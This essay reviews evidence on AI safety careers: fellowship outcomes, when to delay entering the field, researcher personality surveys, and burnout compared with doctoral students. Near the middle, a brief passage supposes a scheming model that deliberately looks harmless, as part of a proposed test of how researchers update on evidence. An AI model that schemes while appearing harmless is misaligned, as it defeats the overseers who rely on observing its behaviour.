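Some fellows go on to do another fellowship. In Christopher Clay's data on 647 alumni, published in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 6.9% of MATS alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 20.2% of alumni of ERA, also a research fellowship. Clay thinks this is because MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, so people tend to reach it last. Both figures are probably too low, because recent alumni have had little time to start another fellowship.

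Three of the 18 people MATS followed up with five months after an extension were unemployed. The 18 seem to be from the group in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, whose extension ran from April to July 2024. MATS said the unemployment was partly because there were more interested researchers than positions.

If these 18 were a random sample of similar fellows, the true unemployment rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 5% and 40%. They had also done well enough to continue after the main programme, so the figures leave out people who quit a job or a degree and never got a place.

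Larger surveys show more encouraging results. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported on 72 earlier alumni, 78% of whom were doing alignment work. But only 46% of those invited had replied, and someone who has just failed to find a job has less reason to answer a survey about career success. In the same survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, which is an encouraging sign for employability but doesn't guarantee a paid job.

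A newer survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. Most of these alumni worked at AI safety organisations, but an unsigned analysis of the survey gives the share as 50–80% or more in its summary and 83–100% in its breakdown by cohort. Successful alumni were also more likely to reply, according to the analysis. MATS says in a recent job advertisement for an *Extension Program Manager* that fellows have typically secured their next career step by the end of an extension. That step can be a job at an AI company, independent funding or "further research", so a fellow may have a next step without having a stable job.

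Mentors' expectations are another imperfect guide. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS mentors thought 23 of 56 fellows could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. But a fellow who is good enough for a job may still not find a vacancy, and the fellows saw funding as a bigger obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start.

Some people do better outside the field. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* wished they had given up on AI safety earlier and was glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. An adviser who measures success only by how many people successfully enter the field would count this person as a failure.

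### When haste makes sense

A simple calculation shows when it is worth waiting a year. Suppose a person has *T* useful years left, perhaps because they expect AI to do their work better after that. If they start now and do one unit of work a year, they will do *T* units in total. If they spend the first year learning, they have *T* − 1 years left but do 1 + *g* units in each, where *g* is the fraction by which the year of learning made them more productive. Waiting is better if

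(*T* − 1)(1 + *g*) > *T*, which is the same as *g* > 1/(*T* − 1).

For a wait of *k* years, the condition becomes *g* > *k*/(*T* − *k*). The table compares one more year of study with three more, roughly the time left after the first year of an American degree.

| Useful years left | Gain needed if waiting one year | Gain needed if waiting three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | no gain is enough |
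| 5 | 25% | 150% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% |
| 40 | 3% | 8% |

Someone with forty working years left should stay in school for almost any degree that teaches them something useful. If they have only five, a three-year degree leaves two years to work, so it would have to make them two and a half times as productive to be worthwhile. A beginner who cannot yet program could improve that much, but someone who already does good research is unlikely to.

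The answer depends heavily on *T*, which nobody knows. Qureshi's 2026 summary of career advice from 80,000 Hours describes three scenarios in which AI outperforms people at most tasks within a couple of years to a few decades. One person's estimate can also change a lot. "College life with short AGI timelines" reports that its author expected AGI in 20 years as a first-year student, in 3 years as a final-year student, and in 5 years at the time of writing. If *T* equals those estimates, a year of study had to raise productivity by 5%, 50% and 25% respectively to be worthwhile. The author avoided hard courses and now regrets skipping some advanced statistics, which would have helped at work.

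Someone unsure of *T* should plan around the average of its possible values rather than the most frightening one. If three years and ten years are equally likely, the average is 6.5 years, and a year of study has to raise productivity by 18% to be worthwhile. Planning only for three years would raise that requirement to 50% and rule out many worthwhile years of study.

The formula also treats every year as equally valuable. *Policy career planning* argues that some periods matter far more than others. In its example of a pandemic, some officials had spent years preparing plans that suddenly became important, while others had made no special preparation but were in the right jobs and reacted quickly. If the years are worth *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, waiting one year is worthwhile if *g* is greater than *v*<sub>1</sub> divided by the sum of all the later values. With three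 years left, and the last worth three times as much as each other year, the required gain falls from 50% to 25%. The required gain rises if the coming year matters most.

A bigger omission is the time it takes to find a job, since the formula assumes that someone who starts now does a full year of useful work. A student who leaves without a job may spend that year sending applications. If the first year produces nothing, and waiting would not delay the first job, then any gain from staying is enough to justify it, however short the timeline. The case for leaving quickly therefore depends on having a position lined up.

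Popular fellowships turn away many capable applicants, so if one person waits a year, someone else will probably take the place. The field then loses only the difference between the two people's work. This weakens the case for hurrying into a popular programme, but not the case for hurrying to do something that nobody else would do.

Finally, the person may turn out to dislike research or be bad at it. The formula compares two routes into the same career and leaves out the chance that the person will want to leave it. It also leaves out money, family and the value of a degree in other careers.

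Even so, the calculation shows that haste alone is not a sign of anxiety. A calm person who expects five useful years, has a job offer and would learn little from another year of classes should leave university, while an anxious person might stay for years because leaving feels dangerous. If a doom-framed message brought in more people who had left university early, it might have selected for people with short timelines, confidence or savings. An adviser learns more by asking how someone reached their estimate of *T* and what would change their mind. The Atlanta student felt an urge to act as soon as possible, but published the arguments on both sides, asked for criticism and allowed several months to decide.

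### What to do before deciding

It makes sense to start with the steps that require the least commitment. Even if someone has only three useful years left, a month spent checking a plan takes less than 3% of that time, and they can do most of the checking while still enrolled or employed.

The adviser can begin by suggesting a small project. Someone who asked online *Should I force myself to work on AGI alignment?* was told to find out first whether they were suited to it. The person who replied had studied public policy and assumed that technical research was for other people. They then worked on proposals for an open problem, started an introductory course, and were surprised to find theoretical research a tolerable fit. A part-time project of a month or two is a better test than a one-evening exercise, because it will probably include a failed experiment and a week when nothing works.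 An experienced researcher should look at the result, since beginners tend to overrate or underrate their own work.

If the project goes well, the adviser should ask what the person would do after leaving. The Harvard graduate asked friends, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate encouraged those with a full-time role in AI safety, but was more hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work, because a student can do both without a gap on their résumé. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan* similarly supported people who leave for an alignment organisation that wants them, but advised many students who are not yet employable to stay.

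A real role has a named employer or mentor, a start date, a salary or stipend and an end date. Someone without such a role can keep applying while they study. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* includes the story of a person who spent six months applying to fellowships without success. One reply recommended taking an introductory course and applying to the competitive paid fellowships just in case, then joining an unpaid programme that is easier to enter, such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, before applying to the paid ones again. This usually means staying at university. It is slower than leaving, but the person loses an afternoon or two on each rejected application rather than a month's rent.

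Next, the person should count their savings in months of ordinary spending. Since some MATS alumni were out of work five months after their extension, it seems prudent to have at least six months' spending saved for after a placement ends, plus the cost of moving home. Someone with less can still switch, but may have to take the first offer. For a person without family support, a short fellowship in an expensive city can be a much bigger risk than it looks from the stipend.

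The person should also keep the option of returning to university. Many universities allow a leave of absence, and a student can ask for the return date and conditions in writing. International students need to check their visas first. Some people who leave may never need the degree, but others find out late that they do. One person who had left college to work on AI safety found that a degree mattered even to people who knew their work and were willing to ignore convention, partly because of how hiring someone without one would look to others. Another left after the first year for a start-up, enjoyed it, and realised about two years later that they needed more formal training to move into AI safety. They transferred to a different university, which they preferred.

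In 2025 a student asked *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* One reply suggested that degrees might even become more useful to employers. If AI helps every applicant do well on a work test, the test becomes a worse measure of ability. Degrees could also become less useful, if employers decide that they no longer prove much either.

*The career and the community* (2019) also argued for patience. It advised most people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to spend their first few working years building skills, contacts and a reputation. It warned that social pressure pushes new graduates towards the movement's own organisations. It also acknowledged that many of its claims were unsubstantiated, and it dates from a time when most people expected to have longer before advanced AI arrived. The warning about social pressure still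 seems useful, because a student whose friends are all applying to the same fellowship may mistake their enthusiasm for a good reason to apply.

The person should decide only after these checks, preferably by a date they set at the start, so that checking does not become a way to delay. There is little reason to hold them back if they have enjoyed the work, have a funded role, can afford for it to end and can return to university. If they have none of these, the adviser can tell them to wait without disputing their AI timelines. An adviser who works for a fellowship should also disclose their stake in the decision.

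### People with more to give up

A student who takes a year off may lose very little, but a forty-year-old may have to give up a senior post, a pension and a professional network, and perhaps ask a partner to leave a job and children to change schools. Someone in that position can be right not to switch careers even if they accept every argument about AI risk.

People switching careers may also have less to learn. Someone with ten years in cybersecurity, law or management has judgement that an eight-week course cannot teach, so it is often useful to ask whether an organisation needs what they already know. A security engineer might be able to protect an AI company's models from theft after a few months of preparation. If the same engineer joins a junior research fellowship, most of that experience may go unused. Qureshi's summary includes a plan for moving into AI risk work within months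 and stresses that the field needs more than technical researchers.

A commenter on "Dropping out isn't a plan" thought programmers could safely quit their jobs to learn about AI safety because they could easily find another. That may be true of a single person with savings and recent experience, but it is poor advice for someone who has a mortgage or works in a profession where a two-year absence is hard to explain.

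Experienced people are also harder to impress. Some residents at Constellation found that senior colleagues were excellent in a crisis but unreliable about ordinary matters, such as explaining what they wanted. Someone from a well-run hospital or newsroom will notice this, while a new graduate may assume that every workplace is the same. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a person switching careers after more than twenty years in public health complained that people in AI safety made incorrect assumptions about newcomers' previous fields. An employer that misunderstands a person's former job is unlikely to give them a suitable new one.

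For these reasons, checking that a real role exists matters even more in mid-career. The adviser can suggest paid consulting, a secondment or a few weeks of leave spent on a specific project, and encourage the person to talk to someone who made a similar move and someone who moved back. The person's partner should hear about the plan before the first interview and have a chance to ask how long the funding lasts.

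## Checking the personality and politics of people already in the field

If alarming messages have been drawing anxious, ideological or hurried people into AI safety for years, a questionnaire given to the many people already in the field might show some trace of it.

Only one survey of alignment researchers seems to have included standard personality tests. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 people, collected early that year. The field has grown since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

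### Who answered

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work for AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. They recruited nearly all their participants by posting an online form on LessWrong, and the company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each participant who had current funding. Most participants were under 30, 84% were men, and 18% led or helped lead an organisation.

Some readers of a longer write-up, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, doubted that the sample was representative. One had abandoned the form because it was too long, and suspected that other busy people had too, leaving mostly junior respondents. The company replied that about 80% of participants had funding and about 75% had worked in the field for more than a year. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood Research.

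The donations give the sceptical reader some support. Participants could choose the recipient, and 37 of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp, one of the easier programmes to enter, though donors may also have thought it needed the money most. But the sample had about nine men for every woman, and MATS commented that its own ratio of men to women in the winter of 2023–24 was twelve to one among mentors and four to one among fellows, so the participants looked more like established researchers. Among applicants to MATS for the following summer, the ratio was only 2.6 to one, so the survey may be a poor guide to the newcomers a recruitment message reaches.

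### More neurotic than whom?

Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of what draws people to AI safety. Critics of doom-framed messages would agree, though most research employers would value the higher openness and conscientiousness.

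The write-up does not give the size of the gap, and a reader who asked for it got no answer. Someone could calculate it from the anonymised responses, which are public in a repository called *Alignment survey dashboard*. For now we know only that the gap was statistically significant, which with samples this large would take a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. Few people would notice a difference that small in a colleague.

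The "general population" was also an odd choice. *EA survey personality traits in the EA community* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) points out that it appears to consist entirely of Brazilians. The figures come from *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023), which tested a personality questionnaire on 3,565 adults recruited through social networks and university emails in late 2020. More than 70% were women.

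Some of this makes the result more impressive. Women usually score higher than men on neuroticism, and 2020 was a frightening year, so one would expect the Brazilian group to be fairly anxious already. But the scores also depend on the form of the questionnaire. The same Brazilians averaged 2.0 for neuroticism on a version with four questions about it and 2.4 on a version with two, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Using different versions for the two groups could by itself create or hide a gap. The Brazilian scores run from 0 to 5, although participants chose answers from 1 to 5, so the two groups' scores may not even be on the same scale.

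A 2018 survey of effective altruists used a better comparison and got the opposite result. About 1,500 people rated how well descriptions such as "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" fitted them, and Sleegers and Moss compared the respondents' scores with those of people of the same sex and age. Male respondents aged 21 to 30 scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than other men of that age, which means a randomly chosen respondent would be calmer than a randomly chosen man from the comparison group about 61% of the time. For men aged 31 to 40, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations.

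AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, a different group from the alignment researchers. They too scored higher on neuroticism than the Brazilians, and the company reported no clear difference between them and the alignment researchers on this trait. The results of two surveys of effective altruists therefore conflict on whether they are unusually anxious. The comparison groups are probably part of the reason. Differences in who took part may also contribute, since AE Studio counted only people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause.

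I would expect a comparison with machine-learning researchers of the same age and sex to shrink the gap, and it might reverse it.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the personality and politics of people already working in AI safety. Such a check would have to account for people who leave. A commenter on Sleegers and Moss's post suggested that jobs funded by short grants may put off anxious people, much as air-traffic control does, even if the work makes those who stay more nervous.

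### What "ideological" could mean

About 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves politically progressive, and only four called themselves conservative. As a group, the researchers valued compassion highly and tradition little, but varied widely in how much they valued liberty.

Having political views does not make someone ideological in the sense that matters for research. Young people in universities and technology companies often lean left, so the shortage of conservatives may have little to do with alarming messages. The effective altruists in AE Studio's other sample were further left, at about 80% progressive. The shortage could still hurt the field, because people who share a political outlook may miss the same objections, and the field increasingly has to persuade politicians of every party.

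Critics may mean instead that people in the field share the same beliefs about AI. More than 60% of participants supported pausing or dramatically slowing its development. Most also thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before human-level AI arrived, which would give them a reason to want more time. But most rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also make AI more capable.

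Concern about catastrophe is also common outside the field, though how common depends on the question asked. In Field's survey of mostly machine-learning researchers, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and concludes that they mostly did not name existential danger. The two results are compatible, since someone can think catastrophic risks deserve concern and still worry more about something else.

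The alignment researchers also misjudged one another. They expected their colleagues to think human-level AI was less than five years away, to see safety and progress in AI as incompatible, and to have little hope of significant progress on alignment. Their colleagues were more moderate than predicted on all three. An outsider who judges the field by its most alarming posts may well make the same mistake.

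None of these answers shows whether people change their minds when they should. High openness is mildly encouraging, but it is a self-description, and people can enjoy new ideas without giving up old ones. The test with an ambiguous record of a model's behaviour would measure this more directly, and Bayes' rule gives a way to score it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is scheming than if it is harmless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence of scheming with a ratio of 2 should raise the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Equally strong evidence of harmlessness, with a ratio of ½, should then bring the person back to 20%. Someone who goes up to 33% but comes down only to 30% has reversed about a fifth of the increase, measured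 in log odds.

Someone who is swayed more by a model's bad behaviour than by its good behaviour may have a good reason. A scheming model would try to look harmless, so good behaviour can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Before the experiment, people with no stake in the question would need to judge the two pieces of evidence equally strong. Otherwise the experimenters might mistake reasonable suspicion for dogma.

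### Hurry, patience and optimism

The survey gives little support to the idea that the field is full of people in a hurry. Most participants did not expect human-level AI within five years. Fewer than 15% had a strong taste for risk, a trait that might lead someone to leave a degree without a job lined up.

More than 70% were also extremely patient about money. The questionnaire asks people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and researchers usually summarise the answers with a discount rate, *k*:

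value today = amount / (1 + *k* × days of delay)

If *k* is 0.01, a promise of $100 in 100 days is worth $50 today. If *k* is 0.001, it is worth about $91. A low *k* is evidence against impulsiveness, but it does not rule out haste about AI. Someone with short timelines can sensibly wait three months for a larger payment and still be in a hurry to start research.

The answers about timelines are the most out of date. The five years they cover end in early 2029, and AI has improved so much since the survey that the same people might answer differently now. A repeat survey could show how many have changed their minds, and whether recent entrants feel more urgency than those who joined before 2024.

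The leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament. They tended to agree with statements about life in general, not AI, such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Berg and colleagues think good leaders need to believe that their efforts will succeed. Only about 22 participants counted as leaders, and founders in many fields may be just as optimistic. Still, the result suggests that people who work on extinction risk need not be gloomy.

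### How people say they came in

The survey did not link anyone's personality to the first message about AI they had encountered. Other surveys have recorded what brought people into the field, but they did not include personality tests.

The largest set of answers comes from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of its staff, gives the results, some of which are below.

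| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

Coefficient Giving funded many of these programmes and found some of the participants through them, which probably raised the programmes' scores. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, before the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and before most of the popular videos.

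People who entered the field by the same route may also have heard different messages. One university group may open with extinction and another with a programming exercise. Even Yudkowsky's 11% is hard to interpret. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, first came across the community at 14 through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which is about clear thinking. He later found AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A careers call with 80,000 Hours, conversations with researchers and a year of internships made the field look like a real job.

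Marius Hobbhahn began with a more alarming text, *Superintelligence*, which someone handed him in his first week of university in 2015. He studied computer science and machine learning for years to prepare, and started Apollo Research only after taking part in MATS in 2023. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening. He said that without Harvard's AI safety group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". His account fits the research on fear appeals, since the group gave an already worried student something to do. But the staff member chose people whose work she admired, so these stories leave out anyone who took the same route and failed.

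Smaller surveys show how much the answers depend on where respondents come from. In the comments on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of a 2021 survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support estimated that half its respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Another commenter offered to privately share a survey that asked 70 people which arguments had converted them. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey, expected to draw about 100 responses, that would compare people's first exposure to the subject with their present views. Of these surveys, it is the closest to what a recruiter needs, but it would not show whether respondents do good research.

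None of these surveys compares how people entered the field with how well they later did. MATS has some of the data needed for this comparison because it tracks its alumni's careers. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone with access to those records reported that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. That ratio measures whether people stay in safety, not how good their work is.

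## Interpreting reports of burnout

Many people who stay in AI safety find it a strain, and a critic of alarming messages could easily cite their distress as proof. The newest figures come from a survey run by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He discussed them with Rodriguez (2026) in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*.

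### What people reported

The survey covered people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes, so its results are not specific to AI safety. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were 25 to 45 years old and had spent less than ten years in their field.

Respondents picked the problems they had experienced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%). More than half also reported some experience of burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), or fear of their own or other people's death (22%).

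About half (52%) said these problems did at least moderate harm to their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression. He also said burnout can mean anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so the 59% probably includes some fairly mild cases.

The percentages may be too high for the field as a whole. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to a survey about "psychological challenges", and people who have had such challenges have more reason to click. Suppose 300 people in a field of 1,000 have experienced burnout. If 16% of them answer but only 5% of the others do, the respondents will include 48 people with burnout and 35 without, a rate of 58% rather than the true 30%. The survey could also underestimate burnout if the most exhausted people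 ignored the invitation.

An older survey, from 2024, covered only AI safety, but it had just 37 respondents, all in Australia or New Zealand. Seventeen worked in the field and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career. Since only 17 respondents worked in the field, at least nine of those 26 did not yet have a job in it. About 83% had at least sometimes felt emotions such as self-doubt or fear of failure. The biggest obstacles they reported were a lack of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors, which have little to do with fear of extinction.

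### Worriers may be more likely to enter

Greenberg has always tended to look for things that could go wrong, and when he was younger he had trouble relaxing at weekends. If AI safety attracts many people like him, they will report a lot of anxiety however well their employers treat them. The survey cannot show whether the field attracts such people, because nobody measured the respondents before they entered the field, and the neuroticism scores of people already in it are hard to interpret.

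The relevant trait might be perfectionism rather than anxiety, and a perfectionist could burn out in almost any career. One person who answers career questions online thinks effective altruism attracts perfectionists and makes their perfectionism worse. That person had felt disenchanted about making too little progress on AI, but also about not becoming a better dancer.

A wish to be special may also play a part. Rodriguez admitted to feeling like one of the few people who could make a difference, and thought this added to her guilt about resting. Greenberg suspects that wanting to be special motivates a fair number of people who work on such problems. A message that everyone may die and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it would appeal strongly to these people, even if they were not anxious.

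Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health gave them no way to say it had helped. They were anxious before they entered, as the critics would predict, but the work seems to have helped them. This fits the research on fear appeals, in which frightened people respond better when they have something useful to do.

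### Work that is hard to put down

Someone who hopes to prevent human extinction always has a reason to work another hour, unlike a programmer at a bank, who can stop work on Friday and assume the bank will still be there on Monday. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough".

Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told Rodriguez that patients often feel a kind of high at first. Many then settle into a constant low-level state of emergency and compulsively check the news. Over the years, some alternate between frantic work and collapse. A senior programme manager in AI safety thought burnout could be common even among people who did not work the longest hours, because the moral stakes made it hard to stop thinking about work.

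Greenberg compares the constant checking to the habits of a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend flies regularly, but only after studying the forecast and finding perfect weather, so he learns that flying is safe for people who check the weather, and he stays afraid. A researcher who reads every post about a new model may be doing something similar, since most of the posts only repeat warnings about a danger the researcher already knew about. If so, changing the habit could bring some relief without changing what the researcher believes about AI.

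*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* blames a lack of hope instead of overwork, and says people become miserable when they work on something they do not expect to succeed. Greenberg's figures suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. If 59% had experienced burnout and 29% depression or hopelessness, then at least half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness. (This is approximate, because slightly different people may have answered each question.)

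If high stakes cause the strain, people who work on other enormous problems, such as factory farming, should feel it too. Greenberg did not report separate results for each cause area, and with so few respondents the groups would be small. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field argues that they have distinctive problems. That may be true, but a therapist mostly sees people who need help, and so cannot easily tell how common these problems are in the field.

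### Pressures found in many jobs

Much of what respondents described could also happen in a field where nobody worries about extinction. Inexperience may explain some of it. *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students*, a 2026 review, found that impostor feelings seem to be strongest early in doctoral training. They are also more likely when students feel they must keep proving that they deserve their place. An AI safety researcher who has to apply for another placement every few months has good reason to feel that pressure.

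Status matters too. Greenberg worries that people in these communities may compete over who can work the hardest, even when nobody admires the result. Rodriguez had told herself she worked hard only to do good, but on reflection she realized she also wanted admiration and her manager's approval.

Some people also cannot get away from the subject. Greenberg, like the resident who described the burnout in Berkeley, has found that people in the San Francisco Bay Area talk about AI even at social events. By contrast, many of the Australians and New Zealanders had too few colleagues nearby.

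A fellowship that replaced a doom-framed advertisement with a technical one would leave all these pressures in place.

### A comparison with young academics

Zsolt Kelly Bene argued for this more ordinary explanation in an online discussion of the survey. He pointed out that people may find it more flattering to blame their distress on the importance of their work than on long hours, competition and uncertain careers. He asked GPT, an OpenAI model, to find similar figures for early-career academics. The table shows the main ones.

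| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Academics | Which academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns | 6,320 doctoral students worldwide, 2019 |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts | 302 doctoral students in Australia |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% had clinically significant symptoms | 15,626 doctoral students in nine studies |
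| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression | 23,469 doctoral students in 16 studies |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% were severely lonely | 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin |
| Considered leaving | 45% (or cutting back) | 51% had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns | 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 2020 |

An AI model can invent or garble figures, so they are worth tracing to their sources. The anxiety and depression figures in the table match *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*. Kelly Bene's footnote mentions only the nine studies of anxiety, but the depression figure comes from 16 studies. The burnout comparison seems to rely on *The Mental Health and Well-Being of Master’s and Doctoral Psychology Students*, a study at one Canadian university. It had only 62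 participants, so chance alone could move a percentage by about 12 points in either direction.

A bigger problem is that the two columns measure different things. A student can rank work–life balance as a top concern without having trouble switching off. Greenberg's respondents ticked a box for impostor syndrome, whereas researchers often use a 20-question scale scored from 20 to 100. *The impostor phenomenon among doctoral students* classes scores of 61 to 80 as frequent impostor feelings and higher scores as intense ones. By that standard, 56% of 130 Romanian psychology students had frequent or intense feelings. The Australian study also found intense impostor thoughts in more than 26% of students. If those students are separate from the 42% in the table, the total is about 68%, which is higher than in Greenberg's survey.

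The anxiety figures are the easiest to misread because they measure different things. Of Greenberg's respondents, 54% reported any anxiety or worry about their work, while 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms, so the figures don't show that his respondents were three times as anxious. Greenberg found very few people with a clinical disorder. On that more comparable measure, his respondents may have been doing better than the students, but he gave no exact figure.

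Some of the academic figures were also collected during the pandemic. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, surveyed the Berlin researchers about life during the German lockdown, when loneliness was to be expected. Six in ten of the postdoctoral researchers thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects.

Rates among doctoral students vary widely even without a pandemic. In *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, 57% scored above the cutoff for moderate to severe depression, more than twice the 24% in the table. AI safety could therefore look unusually healthy or unusually distressed depending on which study of academics it is compared with.

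Another participant in the discussion drew the opposite conclusion from Kelly Bene's table. This person argued that academia has low pay, too many doctoral graduates and little job security, while AI safety is fairly well funded. They reasoned that if people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the danger they work on must be adding to their distress. Kelly Bene replied that many people in AI safety do face such pressures because they move between short placements and grants, although some fellowships pay well. He accepted that existential risk might still contribute.

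Kelly Bene's reply seems right about job security, but the comparison cannot show how much each cause contributes, because two groups can have the same rate of burnout for different reasons. Selection may also affect academia, which has no doom-framed messages to cause it. In *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems*, nearly two thirds of doctoral researchers reported having had a mental health problem at some point in their lives, and some of those problems presumably began before the doctorate.

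### When the same belief causes effort and strain

The discussion had begun with an estimate that mental health problems reduce AI safety's output by 6–7%. Another AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, made the estimate and gave a plausible range of about 3% to 13%. One reader objected that believing the stakes are high makes people anxious but also makes them work hard.

If so, a recruiter who avoided alarming people might get calmer researchers who also put in less effort. If people could become calmer only by caring less, the estimate would also exaggerate how much the field could gain by reducing stress.

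Greenberg thinks people alarmed about AI can keep their beliefs about the danger and lose much of the fear. Borrowing a question from the psychiatrist David Burns, he asks where you would set a dial that controlled your fear. Rodriguez would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero. Greenberg also notes that Olympic athletes who care only about winning still take days off. These are good reasons to doubt that constant fear helps, but they are not evidence about how much research frightened and calm people get done.

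### Measuring people before they start

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people about burnout before they enter AI safety and again a few years later, and to ask similar people in other jobs the same questions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Burnout before starting | Burnout two years later |
|---|---|---|
| People entering AI safety | 40% | 60% |
| Similar people starting other machine-learning jobs | 30% | 45% |

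A survey taken only at the end would find a gap of 15 percentage points, and a critic might blame all of it on the work. But ten of those points were there at the start, so they reflect who entered. Burnout then rose by 15 points among the people in other jobs, which suggests that the early years of a technical career are hard in general. The extra rise in AI safety is

(60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

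Those five points could come from the moral stakes, from shorter contracts or from living with colleagues. It would help to compare AI safety researchers in permanent jobs with those on short placements, and with people on short contracts in a field such as astronomy. If both groups on short contracts were more strained than other engineers but the permanent staff were not, insecurity would be the most likely cause. However, employers might prefer to give permanent jobs to calm people, so the study would have to compare people who had been similar at the start.

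The initial ten points could come from worry about AI instead of temperament, so another comparison group could be people who are equally worried about AI but keep their old jobs. If they became just as strained, their worry would be a better explanation than the work.

Researchers would also have to keep following people who leave. Otherwise a job that drove out everyone with burnout would appear to cause none. They should invite every new hire at a given set of employers to take a general survey about work, because an invitation that mentions psychological challenges attracts people who have them.

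### What employers can do meanwhile

Employers can act without waiting for such a study, but most of the available evidence is weak. In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name it as the most helpful kind of help they had tried. These are self-reports, and people often look for help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway.

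Respondents advised newcomers to work at a sustainable pace, have friends outside the field, and act on early signs such as bad sleep. The study of British doctoral researchers gives some indirect support for this advice. Those who belonged to fewer social groups had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, as did those who worked longer hours or had a more distant relationship with their supervisor. But these are correlations, and depression can make people withdraw from friends or see a supervisor as cold.

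Longer contracts, clear expectations and competent managers would be worth having even if they did not reduce burnout. Kelly Bene argues that such structural changes need to be made only once, while the cost of individual support grows with every new employee. His critic in the discussion replied that academia has known about its own problems for decades without solving them, so it may have few proven remedies to offer.

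Individual support can also be hard to find or use. In *Knowing too much alone*, a coach reports hearing from people who would have to spend most of a therapy session explaining AI before they could talk about their anxiety. The coach acknowledges a professional interest and knows of no study of the problem. Another coach found that therapists and coaches were available but few people contacted them. One directory lists 80 providers, yet this coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from effective altruists in nearly five years, apart from those at conferences. An employer may therefore need to offer time off for appointments as well as a list of names.

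Keeping support separate from supervision also seems wise. A researcher whose therapist, housemate and research mentor all belong to the same small community has nobody outside it to confide in, and may not want to admit exhaustion to someone who can influence their next contract. If the work is confidential, the employer should say clearly what a researcher may tell an outside therapist.

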